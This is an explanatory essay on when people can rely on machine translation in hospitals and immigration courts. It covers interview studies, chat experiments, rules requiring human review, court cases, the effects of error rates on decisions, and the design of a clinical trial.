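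Using an interpreter means that another person hears the patient's private information. A family doctor told Mehandru and colleagues about a Russian-speaking patient who learned during pregnancy that she had HIV and did not want anyone but her husband and the doctor to know. Without an interpreter, the doctor could not explain the antiretroviral drugs during the birth, or why the baby needed them. One caregiver in the later study thought people might be more comfortable discussing sensitive subjects through software, if it were good enough. Others worried about where the software would send their information. Privacy can therefore be a reason to use machine translation or to avoid it, and neither the experiments nor the simple threshold rule accounts for it unless someone includes it in c.

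Ficerai-Garland and colleagues interviewed caregivers between May and August 2024, and few of the caregivers knew any AI tool apart from Google Translate. For languages other than Spanish, the researchers used telephone interpreters and analysed only the English half of each conversation, so interpreters relayed these caregivers' complaints about interpreters. The researchers recruited some caregivers from a list of people interested in taking part in research, who may be more at ease with hospitals than most.

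### Checking the patient instead of the text

A doctor who can't read the translation can still find out what the patient has understood. An orthopaedic surgeon in the 2022 interviews asked patients at the end of each conversation to explain what they had discussed, a method called teach-back. A family doctor whose clinic had no interpreter for Marshallese, a Pacific language, mimed or drew her instructions and had patients mime or draw them back. An obstetrician wondered what the interpreter had said when a patient didn't react to bad news as expected. She also became suspicious when an interpreter took two minutes to interpret a short sentence.

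A quality estimation (QE) label or a backtranslation checks only the text, while teach-back checks whether the patient understood what the doctor meant. If the patient can explain when to take each pill and when to come back, the translation was good enough, even if the Chinese was awkward. If not, the doctor can try again with simpler words or a drawing. Participants in the sender experiments had no patient to ask, so they had to infer from the text how a reader would understand it.

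Teach-back works only if the question needs more than a yes. Clinicians said that patients often claimed, perhaps out of deference, to understand the doctor and then admitted their doubts to a nurse. A wrong answer may also have causes other than the translation. Some of the clinicians' English-speaking patients misunderstood instructions too, and in the London booklet study most readers missed the purpose of the treatment even when they read a professional translation. The doctor needs to explain again whatever the cause, but a doctor who blames the software for every misunderstanding will come to distrust it for errors it didn't make.

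Teach-back has the same weakness as backtranslation when the patient's reply also goes through the software, since a second error can hide the first. It also requires both people to be present, so it can't catch confusion that arises when the patient reads the sheet at home days later.

The interviews don't show how many errors any of these methods caught. Clinicians can't report mistranslations they never noticed, such as when a patient nodded, went home and took the wrong dose. Interviews like these therefore miss the errors that mislead people most.

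### How errors survive a conversation

Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, looked for errors that users had missed by having 19 pairs of people chat through Google Translate in 2021. One person in each pair wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, a language of Nigeria. They played a landlord and a tenant with a building problem, a client and a cleaner, or a parent and a prospective nanny. Each pair had about 20 minutes to settle a disagreement and agree on a time to meet, and ten of the 19 succeeded.

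During the chat, participants saw only their own messages and the translations of their partner's. They marked confusing messages with an emoji that their partner could not see. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each participant and showed them the originals beside the translations. The participants who had written in the other language also knew English, so they could read their partner's original messages and correct the translations of their own.

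Of the 628 turns in these conversations, 236 (38%) either caused some misunderstanding or had a translation that a participant later corrected. When participants could not fully understand a message, they ignored the confusing part 60 times, guessed at its meaning 21 times and asked for clarification 20 times. They replied in general terms, repeated themselves or simplified their own wording eight times in all. The counts are rough because they depend on what participants mentioned in the interviews, but people evidently carried on far more often than they asked for clarification.

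Continuing a conversation despite translation errors can be sensible. One participant thought that perhaps half of the translated sentences were wrong, but worked out the meaning from the sentences around them. People who only need to agree on a time on Thursday don't have to clear up a garbled remark about the weather. Counting faulty sentences would overstate the harm in such a conversation, because people repeat themselves and can often work out the meaning from context.

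Misunderstandings are dangerous when they produce plausible replies. In one session, a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and was trained to use an EpiPen for severe reactions. The Igbo-speaking nanny took the translation to mean that the child was stubborn, and replied, "I can handle them." The parent accepted this as an answer about allergies and moved on. At the start of his interview, the nanny said he had understood everything.

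The nanny and the parent both had evidence that the conversation was going well, since the nanny had a fluent message that made sense and the parent had a relevant answer. More conversation would not necessarily have exposed the error. Asking "Are you sure?" would have got another yes, but asking "What would you do if she ate a cashew?" might have exposed it, for the same reason that teach-back works better than asking whether a patient understands. Robertson and Díaz accept that a real parent would probably check more carefully.

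Asking for clarification is also less reliable in translation than in ordinary conversation, because the software has to translate the question too. In another session, the software distorted a simple clarifying question so badly that the Igbo speaker who received it thought his partner was tired of talking to him. Translation quality can also differ between the two directions. Participants who read English translations from Igbo, Farsi or Spanish marked more messages as confusing than their partners did, while in the Tagalog sessions the Tagalog readers marked more. Someone who receives good translations has little reason to suspect that their own messages are translated worse, and may find the other person's questions odd.

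Robertson and Díaz suggest showing both people the marks on confusing messages, so that a reader could report a problem without having to explain it through the translation software. They also point out that several earlier studies judged translation tools by how clear users found the messages. By that measure, the conversation about the cashew allergy would have counted as a success for the nanny.

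These were role plays, and the participants had some unusual advantages. A bilingual reader can sometimes recognise the English idiom behind a literal translation, and in four of the Farsi sessions both people knew both languages. However, some Igbo speakers could not type the accents and dots that the software needed. Newer systems would probably avoid many of the errors from 2021, so the number of misunderstandings is a poor guide to how common they are in chat today. The allergy misunderstanding is less specific to older systems, because it depended on a translation that read well.

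### Blaming the other person

Translation errors in these chats sometimes affected what participants thought of each other. A tenant wrote in Igbo, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?" The landlord read, "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling," and was surprised by the tone. He had blamed the software for earlier messages that contained untranslated words, but this one was in good English, so he attributed the tone to the tenant. Another participant described messages he received as rude, demanding and even flirtatious, and others thought their partner was blaming them or being disrespectful.

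Rewriting a message to suit the software can produce the same effect. One English speaker, playing a client who needed a building cleaned, kept simplifying a request that his partner did not understand. He would normally have asked, "can you please clean the building for me," but ended up writing that he wanted it cleaned by tomorrow. A rater who compared that message with its translation might find no error, even though the cleaner received an order instead of the request the client had intended.

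Reminding people that they are reading a translation may help. Robertson and Díaz cite a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which people blamed their partner less for errors when they believed MT was in use than when they believed the partner was writing in a second language. As translations become smoother, readers see fewer signs that the text was translated.

These misjudgements can have more serious consequences than an awkward moment. In a 2020 study by Liebling and colleagues, which Robertson and Díaz retell, a woman who had moved to the United States lost a job because she spoke no English and her employer found it too difficult to communicate through a translation app. It is unclear from the story whether the app was inadequate for the job or the employer gave up on it too soon. Most of the experiments treat the other person as someone who receives information or benefits from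 a good decision, but here that person was also an employer, who could decide that the app was not good enough and leave the woman to bear the consequences.

Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* that researchers who want to design for appropriate trust need to study each context of use, because users adapt to the software and to each other in ways specific to that context. Ignoring the unclear parts of a translation works in a chat about a leaking ceiling but could be dangerous with a list of medicines.

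### Rules that decide for the user

Hospitals and public bodies often don't let individual users decide whether to rely on a machine translation. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the regulation issued in 2024, a qualified human translator must review any machine translation these organisations use if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. This clearly covers a discharge sheet that lists three epilepsy drugs, but probably not a notice about parking.

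The review requirement depends on the text, so it applies even when no translator is available. A doctor on a night shift may therefore have to hold back a sheet that the threshold rule would favour handing over. Giving the patient nothing is not a safe way to comply either, because the same regulation requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care. The practical answer is for the hospital to arrange for reviewers before the night shift starts, since a doctor can't. The review requirement applies only to organisations, so it doesn't cover a parent translating with a phone camera.

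One of the paediatricians interviewed in the summer of 2024 described an informal version of such a review. The doctor used a ready-made translation from the hospital's records system if there was one, and otherwise used Google Translate and hoped the interpreter could vouch for the printed text. That is much better than no check, but an interpreter who glances at a page during an appointment may miss an omission that a translator comparing the two texts would catch.

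Kokorelias and colleagues propose a looser scheme with three levels of risk. Staff could use AI translation for appointment notices after basic checks. For routine discharge instructions, a clinician or another member of staff should verify the translation, use teach-back and record which tool they used, with a bilingual check "if feasible". Discussions about consent or the end of life would require a professional interpreter. At the middle level, a clinician who reads no Chinese cannot verify a Chinese text, so without the bilingual check, teach-back is the only way to catch errors. Kokorelias and colleagues also write that it remains unclear whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator is responsible for a translation error, so the nephrologist who expected no support for using Google Translate had reason to be cautious.

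In British immigration cases, applicants bear the cost of certified translation. According to Clarkslegal's *AI vs Home Office approved Translations*, the Home Office still requires certified translations of many documents, such as birth certificates and bank statements, with a translator's confirmation that each is accurate. The requirement is the same for a two-line certificate as for a complicated academic record. A current language model might translate the certificate as well as a translator would, but it can't sign the confirmation, and the official who receives the translation needs someone to take responsibility for it.

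Cost is also leading institutions to consider the software. In July 2026, St James's Hospital in Dublin was asking technology companies for quotations after hiring interpreters 9,382 times the year before, or about 26 times a day (Carlow Nationalist, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, 2026). The same month, Murphy (2026) reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that the Irish courts were spending about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting. These figures do not include the occasions when staff used a phone app or gestures because nobody booked an interpreter.

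Emerson (2026) argued in *Lost in translation*, a December column in the Irish Times, that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Emergency departments are difficult places to use it because staff are in a hurry and mistakes can be serious. But a nurse there can point, examine the patient and ask again, which the reader of a letter cannot do. Success with spoken questions at the bedside would therefore be weak evidence that AI translation works for a witness statement or a sheet that the patient reads at home.

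None of the interview studies measured appropriate reliance, and it cannot be inferred from interpreter bookings or a translation budget. To measure it, a hospital would have to record what staff did with each translation, including those they rejected, and what alternatives they had. It would also need bilingual experts to judge a random sample of the translations, because a sample of complaints would include only errors that someone had noticed.

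### A letter translated with ChatGPT

Courts produce the most detailed records of individual translations. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a decision of 5 October 2026 by the First-tier Tribunal, which hears immigration and asylum appeals in the UK. The Home Office had refused the appellant's application for protection. A witness known as YR supplied a letter in English stating that he and the appellant had taken part in political activities together in Egypt and that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood.

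Near the end of the letter, the judge noticed what looked like a chatbot's question to its user, offering to adapt the text into a formal affidavit or make the wording more neutral. YR first said that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. When the judge asked about AI, YR said he had written it in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge thought it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice the sentence, rather than the appellant's solicitors, who had filed the letter.

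Until then, the judge had been reading a machine translation without knowing it, and so could not decide whether to rely on it. The daughter, who was bilingual, had compared the texts for meaning, a check that most senders in the experiments lacked. The stray sentence was an obvious addition, since nothing in a letter written by YR himself should have corresponded to it, but it still reached the court. The daughter may have checked an earlier copy, or seen the sentence and thought it harmless.

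Nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had translated it, so the case offers little guidance on how a court should treat such evidence. The objection Lee quotes was that YR's account of the appellant's involvement went further than the appellant's own. A translation error could produce that kind of discrepancy. For example, if the software translated an Arabic phrase meaning "well-known member" as "distinguished member", the witness would seem to exaggerate. Nothing in the published extract suggests that this happened, and the daughter had found the meaning the same, but the judge could not have detected such an error from the English.

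According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools*, the UK's higher immigration tribunal warned in another case that putting confidential documents into a tool such as ChatGPT gives up client confidentiality and legal privilege. A lawyer who uploads a document for translation could therefore harm a client even if the translation is perfect.

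A case about human interpreting shows how a translation error can look like a lie. The Upper Tribunal (2026) considered the appeal of a Somali man who said he had worked as a driver for the Ministry of Internal Security and had fled threats from the armed group Al Shabaab. The Home Office's transcript of his asylum interview recorded him as naming the "Ministry of Information" in one answer and the "Ministry of International Security" in another. A judge rejected his claim, partly because his accounts were inconsistent.

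His lawyers then obtained a certified translation of the audio recording, which showed that he had named the Ministry of Internal Security. The transcript had left this out. He had never said "Ministry of Information", and the word "International" came from the interpreter. The Home Office conceded the point, and the tribunal ordered a new hearing before a different judge. The human alternative to machine translation had introduced an error that nearly decided the case, and the judge could not have detected it from the transcript.

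The case also shows why the errors that reach the courts are not representative of all errors. This one was discovered because the interview was recorded, the man's lawyers had the recording translated, and the mistake mattered to the outcome. The Home Office had also relied on an earlier screening interview, in which the man supposedly said he drove for the police. It did not record screening interviews, so nobody could check that answer in the same way.

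## What changes between a simulated decision and a real one

Researchers can score a sender's decisions in an experiment and learn about decisions that affected real patients through interviews, but none of these studies does both. A hospital that wants to give its doctors question-and-answer tables therefore has to guess whether a result from people who imagined a Spanish-speaking neighbour would hold in an emergency department.

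### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of AI explanations into three levels, which also fit quality feedback on translations. Functionally grounded tests involve no users and instead calculate a formal proxy for quality, such as the correlation between QE scores and human ratings. In human-grounded tests, people do a simplified version of the real task, and lay people can replace experts. In application-grounded tests, the intended users do the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to the level of their tests. A high correlation with human ratings supports a claim about a QE model, but not about what doctors will do with its scores.

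The next table places some of the evidence on translation on this scale.

| Evidence | Level | Who decides | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations of QE scores with ratings | no users | nobody | nobody |
| Ki and colleagues | simplified task | online participants with little Spanish | an imagined neighbour |
| Hibbs and colleagues, booklet | simplified task | healthy Bengali and Sylheti speakers | an imagined friend or relative |
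| Mehandru and colleagues | intended users, partial task | physicians | an imagined patient |
| Interviews with clinicians | real use, but not a test | clinicians | a real patient |

The physicians' experiment belongs at the top level because Doshi-Velez and Kim include studies in which experts do only a "simpler or partial task". Mehandru and colleagues call their evaluation "in vivo" but also say that it simulates the decision. Both descriptions are fair, since the participants were physicians and the sentences came from real discharge instructions, but no patient received a translation. The three levels classify studies by their participants and task, not by their consequences, so a study can reach the top level even if the participants' mistakes affect no one.

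### When an easier task gives a different answer

Researchers use simplified tasks in the hope that the design that works best in them will also work best in real use. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this holds in two online experiments about the fat content of meals. Both used a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of the plates. Participants saw its answers explained with either pictures of four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients.

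In the first experiment, 183 people learned how much fat was on each plate and predicted the AI's answer, a common proxy task (an artificial task that stands in for the real one). In the second, 102 people decided for themselves whether a meal exceeded a given level of fat, and 65 of them received the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

Most of the people predicting the AI's answers preferred the pictures (62%), while most of those making their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists (63%). Trust ratings reversed in the same way. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people making their own decisions were correct 63% of the time with pictures and only 48% with lists. Accuracy on the proxy task of predicting the AI's answers was 64% with both, so it would not have revealed this difference. A designer who followed the decision-makers' preferences would have chosen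 the lists, which left people more likely to follow bad advice.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but they can skip it when making their own decisions. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the pictures, as in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention. The translation experiments direct attention similarly. Ki and colleagues had participants judge every sentence twice and rate their confidence each time, whereas a busy doctor can ignore the feedback. Backtranslations and question tables take more reading than a one-line label, so their benefit probably shrinks more in real use.

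The differences in trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale, though both experiments gave the same main results when the researchers repeated them. The "actual" decisions were part of an online experiment that paid $5, and they did not determine what anyone ate. The study is therefore good evidence that results can change from one simulated task to another, but it did not measure what changes when a decision has real consequences.

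### What happens to the scores when errors are rare

Half of the sentences in Ki and colleagues' experiment were unsafe to share. In the 2019 audit by Khoong and colleagues, 8% of Chinese sentences and 2% of Spanish ones contained a potentially harmful error. Ki and colleagues' appendix gives accuracy separately for safe and unsafe sentences, so we can calculate what participants' overall accuracy would have been at the audit's error rates if they had judged each kind of sentence in the same way.

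Participants who saw highlighted errors were right about 75.3% of safe sentences and 54.6% of unsafe ones. For those who read a language model's explanation, the figures were 70.9% and 68.1%. If u is the share of sentences that are unsafe, s the accuracy on safe sentences and t the accuracy on unsafe ones, then:

accuracy = (1 − u) × s + u × t

For the cost, suppose that sending a sentence to a bilingual reviewer costs 1, that the reviewer is always right, and that sharing an unsafe sentence costs L. The average cost per sentence is:

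cost = (1 − u) × (1 − s) + u × t + u × (1 − t) × L

The first two terms count the safe and unsafe sentences that go to the reviewer, and the third counts the unsafe sentences the sender shares. The next table gives costs per 100 sentences, using an invented L of 20.

| Unsafe | Measure | Highlighted errors | Explanations | Share everything | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | accuracy | 65% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
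| 50% | cost | 494 | 368 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 8% | accuracy | 74% | 71% | 92% | 8% |
| 8% | cost | 100 | 83 | 160 | 100 |
| 2% | accuracy | 75% | 71% | 98% | 2% |
| 2% | cost | 43 | 43 | 40 | 100 |

People make more accurate decisions with explanations than with highlights when half the sentences are unsafe, but less accurate ones when fewer than about 25% are. Below about 12%, people with explanations would be less accurate than people with no feedback, because they withhold more good sentences.

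The ranking of explanations and highlights by cost does not reverse in any way that matters. When 2% of sentences are unsafe, explanations cost less than sharing everything once an error costs about 22 times as much as a review. Highlights do so only at about 23 times, and by then explanations already cost less than highlights. The same is true at all other error rates. If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, sharing everything costs the equivalent of 100 reviews per 100 sentences, even though it is the right decision for 98% of them, compared with 71 with highlights and 62 with explanations.

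The best policy also changes with the error rate. With a penalty of 20 per error, the sender's best option of these four is to have everything reviewed when half the sentences are unsafe, to use the explanations when 8% are, and to share everything when 2% are. The question tables had the highest accuracy on both safe sentences (84.8%) and unsafe ones (68.7%), so they outperform the other feedback at every error rate. The gap between highlights and explanations on safe sentences is small enough to be due to chance, so the reversal is more a warning about the method than a finding about those two kinds of feedback.

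### People also behave differently when errors are rare

The recalculation assumes that senders would judge each sentence the same way however rare errors were. Research on breast cancer screening suggests otherwise. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Half of these mammograms showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that cancer was present in only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

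The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% versus 27%), though not significantly fewer in the statistical sense. Evans and colleagues interpret the pattern mainly as a change of criterion, meaning that radiologists need stronger evidence to report cancer when it is rare.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so other differences may have caused part of the gap. Lack of motivation is an unlikely cause, since in the clinic the radiologists thought they were reading real patients' scans. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites, participants also missed more targets when targets were rarer. They missed 7% when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did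 and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Senders who rarely meet a bad translation would probably share more translations, both good and bad. The radiologists' signal detection criterion moved by about 0.44 between the laboratory and the clinic. If the people who read explanations shifted by the same amount towards sharing, they would pass on about 84% of good sentences instead of 71%, and about 49% of bad ones instead of 32%. With 2% of sentences unsafe and a penalty of 20 per error, their total penalty per 100 sentences would fall from 43 to about 36, so sharing more freely when errors are rare can be sensible. With a penalty of 50 per error, the total would rise from 62 to about 66.

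### Other differences between a study and a clinic

The other differences push in both directions, so no single correction turns an experiment's result into a prediction for a clinic.

Real stakes probably make senders more cautious. Ki and colleagues paid participants $5, plus $2 if they got more than 70% of decisions right, so participants comfortably above that mark earned nothing more by taking extra care. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) warns that in crowdsourced studies, money can become the main motive instead of the imagined stakes. A doctor who pictures a particular patient taking the wrong dose has a stronger reason to withhold a doubtful translation. It is less certain that the doctor will also examine the translation more closely, because Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis.

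Liability also gives physicians a reason to withhold translations, whether good or bad. Mehandru and colleagues told the physicians in their experiment to ignore liability, so physicians at work may share fewer translations than those participants did. Some may instead use a translation app on their own phone, in which case hospital records would understate how much they rely on machine translation.

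A shortage of alternatives has the opposite effect and should make doctors more willing to share a machine translation. The physicians could assume that an interpreter had already helped, and Ki and colleagues' participants could ask for a bilingual review without penalty. In many hospitals, though, a patient whose doctor withholds the machine translation goes home with an English sheet. A hospital could change this by offering a quicker alternative. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025) compared translations by ChatGPT-4o, by professional linguists, and by linguists editing the AI's draft. If editing a draft takes an hour and a full translation takes days, offering edited drafts would let doctors withhold more machine translations.

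Time pressure reduces checking. The median participant in Ki and colleagues' study took 15 minutes to make 40 judgements and answer some survey questions, or at most 22 seconds per judgement. At that pace, a doctor would need almost four minutes to check a ten-sentence sheet. Doctors with less time will skim or skip the feedback and benefit less from it.

Deciding whether to share a whole sheet is harder than deciding on a sentence. The people with question tables correctly shared 84.8% of safe sentences. If a doctor with the same skill judged each sentence independently and withheld a sheet whenever any sentence looked wrong, a flawless ten-sentence sheet would be shared only 19% of the time (0.848¹⁰). Doctors would not tolerate that for long and would start to overlook minor doubts, so they would miss more real errors. Faulty sheets are also more common than faulty sentences (if 2% of sentences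 had errors, about 18% of ten-sentence sheets would contain at least one). A study that used whole sheets would have to allow for both effects.

Senders may learn to ignore warnings with repeated use. When half the sentences were unsafe, about 70% of those withheld by people with explanations really were unsafe. If only 2% were unsafe and people behaved the same way, only about 5% of the withheld sentences would be unsafe. A doctor who sent these sentences for review would be told 19 times out of 20 that nothing was wrong, and such false alarms are a familiar cause of disuse. The doctor would seldom hear about errors that reached patients, because patients rarely report them. Experience would therefore encourage the doctor to share more sentences, whether or not that was the better choice. A single session can't show this effect, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have done little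 work on how reliance develops over time.

The patient can also change how much a decision matters. The experiments with senders ended at the sender's decision, and each translation counted as either right or wrong. A real patient may phone with a question or fail a teach-back question, which makes a bad translation less harmful than its gold label suggests. A good translation may also help less than its label suggests. In Hibbs and colleagues' study, most readers missed the purpose of the treatment even in the professional version. Both effects reduce the difference between a right and a wrong decision, except when the error reads smoothly and the patient reads the sheet alone.

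### What controlled studies do better

It is hard to learn in a clinic why a particular kind of feedback works, because doctors use software in some situations and interpreters in others. Comparing patients who did and did not get a machine translation would mix up the effect of the translation with the effect of the situation. Random assignment separates the two. It also let Mehandru and colleagues compare two kinds of feedback on the same sentences, which would never happen in normal work.

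Controlled studies also let researchers include enough errors to study. In Ki and colleagues' study, each participant judged ten unsafe sentences. If 2% of sentences were unsafe, a participant would have to judge about 500 to see ten, which would take more than six hours at that study's pace. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, whereas a clinic would have to pay bilingual experts to find them, and no patient took the wrong drug because a participant was careless.

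These advantages make experiments the right place to eliminate weak designs. Highlighting Spanish words for people who cannot read Spanish did little even when participants had time and a reason to look, so a hospital has no good reason to try it on patients. Feedback that does well in an experiment still needs to be tested with busy doctors to find out whether they will use it.

### A trial in a working clinic

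A trial could compare doctors who get a machine translation of each discharge sheet with doctors who also get a question table. Hospitals can run randomised trials with patients who have limited English. Boston Medical Center's *Tools to Improve Discharge Equity (TIDE) Pilot RCT*, now complete, compared standard care for these patients with a package of tools that included a bilingual medication calendar and an audio recording of the nurse's explanation.

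The trial should randomise doctors, not sheets. A doctor who saw question tables for half of their patients might learn which kinds of sentence are mistranslated and apply this to the other half, which would make the tables look less useful than they are. Each doctor could choose to hand over the machine translation, reword the English, request a professional translation or give the patient only the English sheet.

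US rules require a qualified translator to review such a sheet, so the trial would need reviewers on call to check what the doctors approved before patients received it. Doctors who know about this review may become less careful. The hospital could avoid the problem by starting with texts that don't need review, such as simple appointment notices, but few errors in those would be harmful.

For every sheet, the software should record:

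- the English text, each version of the translation and the system that produced it;
- the feedback the doctor opened and how long they looked at it;
- the doctor's decision, including translations they rejected;
- the alternatives available at that moment and the expected wait for each;
- what the patient finally received, and how the patient explained the instructions in a call two days later.

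Two bilingual clinicians would rate each translation for harmful errors without knowing the doctor's group or decision, and a third would settle disagreements. They would also have to rate the rejected translations to determine how many good ones the doctors had withheld. Hibbs and colleagues similarly kept their assessors unaware of which translation was which, and they also registered their analysis plan.

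The main outcome would be the share of sheets with a harmful error that doctors approve. Because doctors may reword the English after seeing the feedback, the raters should classify each sheet by its first translation, and count it as approved only if the final version is still harmful. For a difference between proportions p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of faulty sheets needed in each group is:

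n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. In Ki and colleagues' study, participants shared 49% of bad translations without feedback and 31% with question tables. Detecting a difference of that size would require 113 faulty sheets per group. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, so they carry less information than decisions by different doctors. If each doctor meets five faulty sheets and the correlation between their decisions is 0.1, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4, which brings it to 158 per group.

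The total number of sheets depends on how rare the errors are. The last column shows the case where the tables work only half as well in a clinic, which would lower the share from 49% to 40%.

| Sheets with a harmful error | Total sheets, full effect | Total sheets, half the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | about 1,800 | about 7,400 |
| 8% | about 4,000 | about 16,600 |
| 2% | about 15,800 | about 66,400 |

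A department that discharged 20 such patients a day would need more than two years to collect 15,800 sheets. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every sheet, the rating alone would take over 5,000 hours in total. They could save time by rating every sheet that a good QE model flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results. But each error in the random sample would count for many sheets, which would make the estimate less precise.

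Evans and colleagues offer another way to save time: slipping cases with known answers into normal work. Their software blocked official reports on these cases, and they suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks. An emergency doctor would notice a sheet for a patient who did not exist, so the method would work better in an office where staff approve translated letters to people they have never met. The planted letters should contain errors that real systems made, and the office's software would have to stop the letters from going out.

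The planted letters also have to be rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory simulation in which participants found more of the real targets when fake ones were added. However, false alarms almost tripled in one experiment. If an office planted too many bad letters, its staff would become as suspicious as participants in an experiment, and the trial would no longer measure how they normally decide.
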